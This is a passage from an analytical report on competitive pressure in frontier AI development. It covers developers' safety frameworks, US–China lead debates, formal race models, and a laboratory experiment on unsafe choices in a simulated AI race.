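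In the new policy, Anthropic still says it will maintain some safeguards whatever its rivals do. For example, it promises to keep or improve its protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic follows them unconditionally only where they match its own plans. An appendix sets out three further commitments that depend on competitors.

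| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' efforts to reduce risk | Yes, until it does |
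| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI-driven research appears to have doubled the earlier pace of AI progress and the acceleration looks likely to continue. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without people. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This isn't necessarily enough to meet the second test, because the policy has specified since July that progress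 must actually speed up, not just be faster than it would have been without AI.

### Two months behind or a year behind

Suppose Anthropic has built a highly capable model and needs eight more months of work before it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Its only competitor has weak safeguards and is a year behind. The policy gives no number for a "significant lead", so suppose Anthropic sets it at anything over two months. It must then delay for all eight months, and would still be four months ahead at the end if the competitor kept up its pace. If the work took 14 months, Anthropic would have to wait ten months and could then go ahead with four months of safety work unfinished.

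If the same competitor is only two months behind, Anthropic has no significant lead, so the policy lets it continue immediately with all eight months of work still to do. If the competitor instead had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to delay until its own safeguards were as strong.

The promise to delay applies only if no competitor will soon have such a model, so with both competitors in the market, it depends on the closer one. If the developer two months behind were American and the one a year behind were Chinese, the result would depend on which countries' developers Anthropic counted as competitors. It would have to delay for eight months to do the safety work first if it counted only Chinese developers, but it would not have to delay if it also counted American ones.

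The policy leaves that choice largely to Anthropic, since it refers to "relevant" competitors without naming any. It also requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which will be hard to get if competitors keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. A competitor that is a year behind but hides its progress could therefore have the same effect as one that is two months behind.

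Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's safety case is good enough. If the case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the company must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's mission. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

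Anthropic can do more than the minimum these rules set. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, without waiting for competitors to do the same. This delay is hard to reconcile with the view that the company acts only when its rivals do.

### What other developers promised

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with advice from an internal safety group.

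The size of a competitor's lag affects only when it could trigger the clause. If OpenAI finished a high-risk system today, a careless competitor two months behind could trigger the clause in two months, and one a year behind could trigger it in a year. OpenAI would have to meet its own requirements in full until a competitor's release triggered the clause. Anthropic's promise to delay, by contrast, can lapse before a competitor releases anything.

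Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. The framework did not specify how large a lead would matter or how the company would decide that others had fallen short.

In its framework, from the same month, Meta compares its models with what is already available. It said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it listed. Once a competitor had released a model that could do the same damage, Meta could presumably argue more easily that its own was not unique. On that reading, one careless release could loosen the limits on the next developer, even if neither was trying to win a race.

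Comparison with competitors can also improve safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's experience, which outsiders would find hard to check.

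### How much of a lead is enough?

Amodei applies reasoning like that in Anthropic's policy to countries. In his September essay, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because slowing more would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He therefore wants to use export controls and measures against distillation to keep that lead as large as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time creates an unresolved tension.

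Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Some looked beyond model quality to other Chinese strengths, many of which Qian considers irrelevant to frontier AI. If people keep switching to whichever comparison makes China look strongest, a larger lead may never make them comfortable with slowing down.

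The size of the American lead may also depend on what American developers do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers held each new model back for six months of safety testing, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American research would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. These estimates are untested, and they would be too optimistic if Chinese developers got most of their help from stolen secrets or shared ideas, which a delayed release does not stop.

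### Whom Chinese developers are chasing

Chinese developers also measure themselves against American ones, but they don't necessarily see themselves as racing toward the same goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that people often put the gap with the United States at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He treats the American frontier as a standard rather than a threat, and his comment suggests that DeepSeek could close the gap by doing more original research.

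Like Alibaba's chief executive, the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. Transformer argues that the companies' spending does not match this ambition. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. As with China's national spending, the companies' low spending may reflect limited means rather than different goals.

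Some Chinese developers have made safety promises alongside their American rivals. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Both sets are voluntary, so a signature is weak evidence of how much a company spends on safety.

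American race framing may make such promises harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

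## What formal models say about relative standing and safety

Formal models cover the last step of the chain, where an actor that already has a rival and perceives a gap decides how much to invest in safety. Theorists assume what each actor wants and knows, then work out what it would do. Actors do not choose their reference group in any of the models below. The choice of reference group affects the results only through how much an actor minds a rival doing well. This is represented as a weight on relative gains in older work on international relations and as enmity in race models.

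### When a state pays for shared safety

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed that a state judges an outcome by the formula

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is the weight it puts on the gap between them. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If *k* is 1, falling 5 behind its rival hurts the state as much as losing 5 of its own gain. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database, credits Grieco with bringing relative gains into game theory.

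To see what this means for safety, suppose a state can pay a cost *c* for research that makes AI less likely to cause a global disaster. The research is worth *b* to the state and *b* to its rival, who pays nothing. The state gains *b* − *c*, the rival gains *b*, and the state falls behind by *c*. Its satisfaction is therefore

*U* = (*b* − *c*) − *kc* = *b* − *c*(1 + *k*)

The state pays only if *b* is greater than *c*(1 + *k*). If the research costs 10 and is worth 12, a state that ignores the gap will pay for it. A state with a *k* of 0.5 would need a benefit of more than 15, so it refuses, even though the research would leave it better off in absolute terms.

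The same government could decide either way depending on its rival. It would pay if it gave a gap with an ally a weight of 0.1, because the benefit would have to exceed only 11, but not if it gave a gap with an adversary a weight of 0.5.

Delay can be harder to justify than research. If slowing down gives a state's rival customers or a military advantage worth *g*, the benefit has to exceed *c*(1 + *k*) + *kg*. A government might therefore fund a safety institute and still refuse to delay a model.

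If the rival also pays *c*, there is no gap, and *k* drops out of the calculation. The state then pays whenever *b* is greater than *c*, even if the rival's money buys no additional safety. But this works only if the rival pays on condition that the state does. Suppose the rival pays regardless, and each payment buys safety worth *b* to both. If the state pays, its satisfaction is 2*b* − *c*. If it doesn't, it still gains *b* from the rival's payment and gets ahead by *c*, so its satisfaction is *b* + *kc*. It therefore pays only if *b* exceeds *c*(1 + *k*), as before. Under this formula, a country that pays unconditionally does not change its rival's decision.

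### More rivals, and the source of the worry

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less when more than two states compete. They also matter much less if the states would not have faced a prisoner's dilemma without them.

An example shows why having more rivals can make a state more willing to cooperate. Suppose a deal would give a state 10 and its partner 20, and *k* is 2. If they are the only two states, the first state's satisfaction is 10 − 2 × 10 = −10, so it refuses. If it has five rivals, including its partner, and weighs them equally, it falls 10 behind its partner but moves 10 ahead of each of the other four, which gain nothing. On average it is 6 ahead, so its satisfaction is 10 + 2 × 6 = 22, and it accepts.

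Safety may be an exception, because states that don't pay for it benefit too. A state that pays alone falls *c* behind all five rivals, so the average gap is still *c* and the benefit still has to exceed *c*(1 + *k*). In the CORDIS project summary, the researcher makes a similar objection, claiming to have shown in a master's dissertation that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods with many actors. A dissertation is weak evidence, but the arithmetic supports the claim in this case. More rivals would help if several of them agreed to pay too. If three of the five matched the payment, the average gap would fall to 0.4*c*.

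Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned where *k* comes from. He argued that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could later use them in a war, and that they have no built-in preference for being ahead. He also argued that states can cooperate more easily when fighting is too costly to be a realistic option.

If Powell is right, a government cannot reduce its worry just by comparing itself with a friendlier country, because the dangerous one would still be there. The comparison would change its safety decisions only if the government had mistaken a harmless country for a threat, or if officials responded to the comparison itself rather than to the danger.

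### How enmity limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

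Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader would like to be completely safe, but precautions lower its score and could let the second team overtake it. To win, the second team has to set its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage in capability.

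If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning is then worth about 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team overtakes. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth under 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team no longer has a reason to overtake.

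If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the second team wants to overtake when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

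A lead large enough for complete safety against a friendly rival makes disaster probable against a hostile one. The second team's hostility limits the leader because the leader has to keep that team from wanting to overtake it. A leader that feels no hostility itself could still have to cut its precautions because its rival is hostile.

On this scale, a two-month lead counts as 0.2 if a developer could finish ten months earlier by abandoning every precaution. Nobody knows how many months that would really save, and skipping half the precautions might save much more or much less than half the time. The formula is therefore more useful for showing whether safety rises or falls than for predicting how safe a developer will be.

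Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity towards each other. If enmity varied, the leader would roughly have to divide its lead over each rival by that rival's enmity (Δ/*e*) and set its safety level no higher than the lowest result. Suppose an American developer is one month ahead of another American company, whose enmity towards it is 0.2, and six months ahead of a Chinese company, whose enmity is 0.9. If full precautions would take ten months, the Chinese company would limit the leader's safety level to 0.67 and the American company would limit it to 0.5. The less hostile rival would matter more because it is much closer. A developer that compared itself only with China would choose 0.67, and the other American company would have a reason to overtake it.

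### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more compared with skipping precautions. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
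|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three cases. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, so a leader that can see its rivals has to cut safety more. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two fully informed teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%.

The race is always safest when nobody knows any team's capability. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions, and the extra risk outweighs the safety gained when other leaders know they are far ahead. The other patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more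 likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut its precautions.

These results assume that any information a team has is correct. Applying the formula to a leader that underestimates its lead suggests that the mistake could make disaster more likely. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8. A leader that believed its lead was only 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.4, raising the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes the same danger, in which an actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. But an actor that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

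Whether openness helps on balance depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In Trager's model, states run less risk when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, the highest score wins however small the margin, so their warning about information may apply mainly to contests of that kind and less to the commercial AI market, where a company can come second and still have plenty of customers.

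### A laggard with a chance of winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader always wins, and the danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, more of the danger comes from the laggard. In its model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds, and learning more lets them use a version of a given power more safely. In each round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states.

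In a simplified version of the laggard's decision, winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. If the laggard holds back, it certainly loses. If it rushes its technology into use, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. The gamble of rushing is better than holding back if *e* is greater than *d*/(*p* + *d*).

With a 10% chance of disaster, a laggard that has a 40% chance of winning gambles if its enmity is above 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.5 if its chance of winning is 10%, and to 0.83 if its chance is 2%. A state with an enmity of 0.6 would gamble in the first two cases but not the third. The full model also gives the laggard some chance of catching up if it waits, which makes waiting more attractive.

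The effect of closing the gap therefore depends on enmity and on the laggard's capability. If a hostile and capable laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because the laggard can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up raises the risk because both states then have something worth deploying.

Participants who fell behind in the simulated race described earlier also had stronger incentives to take risks. But the simulation did not measure enmity, and the laggard's behaviour in this model depends on it.

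The model suggests that a moderate American lead over China could be worse than a tie or a very large lead, provided China is hostile enough to gamble on safety and capable enough to have a chance of winning. Export controls that kept Chinese developers a few months behind could then encourage them to cut corners. But if enmity is moderate, the same controls could lower the risk. Anyone using the model to argue for or against export controls first has to estimate how much each government fears the other's victory, and Chinese leaders' public statements leave that unclear.

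*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can backfire. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a limited version with a 5% chance. Researchers then reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 15%. If both states now consider it worth using, the risk they run triples from 5% to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. It cannot happen in this way if states already use the most powerful version, which is more likely when enmity between them is high. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, though lower enmity is still better.

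### Why the two models disagree about a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a fully informed leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and that tied teams take none. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a close race can be safer than one with a frustrated laggard. Three differences in their assumptions explain most of the disagreement.

- **Chance of winning.** In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, so level rivals each gain a lot from cutting slightly more than the other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* either state can win, and one that has caught up can be cautious without giving up its chance.
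- **Time.** Teams in the older model choose their safety level once. States in the newer one can wait, learn and deploy a safer version later.
- **Who can cause a disaster.** Only the winner can do so in the older model. In the newer one a laggard can cause a disaster without winning, and a leader may deploy early to end the race before that happens.

The newer assumptions seem closer to how companies release AI models, because companies can learn from one release before the next and several of them stay in business. The older assumptions might fit a final race to build a system that gives its owner a permanent advantage. Anyone who believes the strong race story discussed earlier should therefore worry more about a close race than someone who expects competition to continue for decades.

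Both models assume that a disaster is at least as bad as losing. When Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, he may have meant that the risks of imperfect alignment are small. If he instead meant that a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control of AI, his enmity would be above 1, which neither model covers.

### Many firms chasing one prize

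In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms affects the race to build AGI. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms move some resources from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if one of them builds it.

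Adding rivals thus has the opposite effect here from the one Snidal described. In his model, states could make a deal with one partner and move ahead of everyone else. In a race for a single prize, each additional firm could also win it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms keep racing because their rivals would carry on without them, and a firm that dropped out would presumably still suffer from any catastrophe those rivals caused. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In some circumstances, consolidation or cautious development by a public body can improve matters.

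A rival can also make a firm slower to release an AI system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system immediately or test it first. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but it also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. A firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe.

If going first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, so a firm that waits risks facing a successful rival with a head start. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. In those cases, a firm could start the race because it wrongly believed its rival was about to release.

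But if private testing is imprecise, a firm may prefer to let its rival experiment on the public and learn from the results. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, compared with what would maximize their joint profits. When the risk is high enough, neither would release early even if they cooperated. These results apply best to harms that a company can stop by withdrawing a product. They apply less well to a system that has escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

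### When rivals can slow down together

In most of these models, firms have little opportunity to respond to each other's restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions know about controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond that threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

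The firms may race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the laggard always races to catch up, while the leader goes a certain distance past the threshold and then pauses until either safety or the laggard catches up. Firms that are tied at the threshold advance no faster than safety does.

Suppose the two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety advances at 60% of full racing speed. If both pace themselves, going no faster than safety advances, their profits grow by 6% a year and they run no risk of disaster. Pacing lowers their growth by four percentage points, so both are better off pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 4% a year. But a firm's profits would grow by more than 10% a year if it raced while its rival paced itself, so a shared interest in pacing is not always enough to prevent a race.

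Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, they could settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is stable but endless racing is not. Patience and faster progress in safety also favour pacing.

Being behind has little effect on safety in this model, because the laggard adds no risk until it takes the lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard can cause a disaster with inferior technology. The assumption that laggards add no risk is more plausible for loss of control over the most advanced systems than for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a less capable AI system might be enough to assist with those.

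The model also assumes that both firms know how dangerous racing is. Developers disagree about this, and a developer that thought the danger was low would have less reason to slow down, however high it really was.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. A firm that can conceal its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an informal agreement. Secrecy similarly weakens Anthropic's promise to delay.

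Secrecy is dangerous in this model, while in *Racing to the Precipice* ignorance makes teams safer. The results differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Information shows the leader that it can take only a few precautions if it wants to stay ahead, and no team can later reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing. Firms that compete for years can do both, so the case for transparency about unreleased models is stronger for them.

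### Distrust and endless racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had examined trust two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms that advance until they decide to stop, and cannot restart. In the model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so firms can keep earning money after they stop. When the danger is high compared with the profits from further progress, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

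If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both do stop, though they may go further than a monopolist would. Each firm compares how fast further progress would increase its profits if its rival stood still with how fast that progress would bring on a disaster. Once the second rate is higher, the firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is lowest, racing to disaster is the only outcome, even if both firms are willing to stop. With moderate trust they may stop at once or never, and with high trust the chance that two willing firms race forever becomes very small.

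Race framing could therefore reduce safety without changing anyone's capability. American officials have argued that authoritarian competitors would ignore a global pause. If they believed this strongly enough, the model would predict endless racing whether or not the belief was true. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but they wrote the model for two profit-seeking firms. Governments can do things the firms in the model cannot, such as sign a treaty, inspect a data centre or threaten sanctions.

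At moderate levels of trust, faster monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop immediately, because each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast monitoring makes the agreement workable again. A verification system that took months to detect a violation might therefore disappoint governments that expected any improvement in monitoring to make a pause easier.

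### How much slower would a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan models three equal labs that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

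The three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power they could all spend on capability research so as to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan measures danger on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to 1.39. Labs under the common rule would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced the danger by more than 0.0025, which equals the loss from waiting a month. Labs that each counted a third of the danger would require a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. The racing labs require 0.083, and Gan attributes the increase from 0.0075 to the contest.

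Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is smaller if one removes the other force first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the initial chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

These shares depend on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that allocation. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the labs' behaviour, but the real strength may be different. The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. If the race took less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed were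 below about 11.8%, no strength of contest would produce the assumed allocation.

Comparing different kinds of safety investment may be more useful. If every racing lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. That is a large improvement, but the common speed limit would reduce the risk much more. In this scenario, a researcher who tracked only safety budgets would miss most of what could make development safer.

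Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it could reduce risk through extra safety work but wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up.

Restraint by one lab would also achieve much less than a common rule, since its rivals would slow down only partly. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would improve safety somewhat at Anthropic and a little elsewhere. If labs published all capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. But in practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

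The labs in Gan's model are equal, so it does not show how a leader and a laggard would differ. Among the models that do compare positions, results conflict most sharply when rivals are level. None of these models includes a government that wants a high rank for its own sake or takes risks because it has missed a performance target.

| Model | When the actor is ahead | When rivals are level | When the actor is behind |
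|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with all capabilities known | Lowers safety if its lead is smaller than enmity | Lowers safety to zero if there is any enmity | Could overtake by cutting precautions, which limits the leader's safety |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | May deploy early to forestall a reckless laggard | Can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the laggard capable, but riskier if enmity is moderate | Lowers safety if enmity is high and it has a real chance of winning |
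| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that can pause and resume | Goes past the safety threshold, then pauses if pacing holds | Lowers safety if danger is low, or if both expect a race at intermediate danger | Races, but adds no risk until it takes the lead |
| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop for good | A firm left alone in the race stops once further progress is not worth the danger | Lowers safety if trust is low or news of a stop travels slowly | Has stopped, and adds no further risk |
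| Choi and colleagues | Not modelled | Lowers safety if going first brings a large advantage, but may wait to learn from a rival's release | Not modelled |
| Gan | Not modelled | Lowers safety by racing for the prize and ignoring the danger to other labs | Not modelled |

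## What laboratory experiments show about falling behind

Experiments can test whether people who perceive a gap make the safety decisions that formal models predict. Only one of the experiments below lets players trade safety for speed in an AI race. The others measure how much effort people make or how much financial risk they take when they are ahead, level or behind.

### A race for two pounds

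In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more that round. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival, who earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and two Safe players earned 1 each.

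The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

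Suppose the maximum is 60%. Player A opens with Unsafe and player B with Safe, and both then play Safe for three rounds. A now leads 4.5 steps to 4. A plays Safe again in round 5, and the race ends.

| B's choice in round 5 | Final steps (A, B) | Chance of a setback | A's expected earnings | B's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.5, 5 | 12% for A, none for B | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe | 5.5, 5.5 | 12% for each | 49.3 | 49.3 |

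A single Unsafe choice raises B's expected earnings more than tenfold. If the maximum were 90%, B's risk would be 18% and B would still expect to earn 45.9 units.

Over a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

### The registered predictions failed

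Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would be related to Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The example suggests one possible reason, which is that a single Unsafe choice brings a large gain at either risk level for a player who is half a step behind.

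The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people may respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the groups played months apart, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, Fernández Domingos and Han found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

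All the findings about race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. Analysing the same data in many ways will turn up some patterns by chance, so these results need a new experiment to confirm them.

### Copying the rival

The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people and estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with the previous round's choices and the gap in steps. The clearest result is that players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their opponent were more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this means choosing it about 65% of the time.

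Even this result is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient there is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), which would raise a 50% probability to 57%. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players chose Unsafe often throughout.

The position result depends on what happened in the previous round. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead was associated with less Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048) in a regression that controls for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (*p* = 0.113). The registered type of analysis gives −0.286 (*p* = 0.064).

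The coefficient is 0.466 higher for players who had just chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.011). If their opponent had chosen Safe, the total is −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so being ahead was no longer associated with safer play. The table applies the same arithmetic to all four situations, for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with their opponent.

| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Combined coefficient | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
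|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 43% | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.170 | 54% | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.205 | 55% | 45% |

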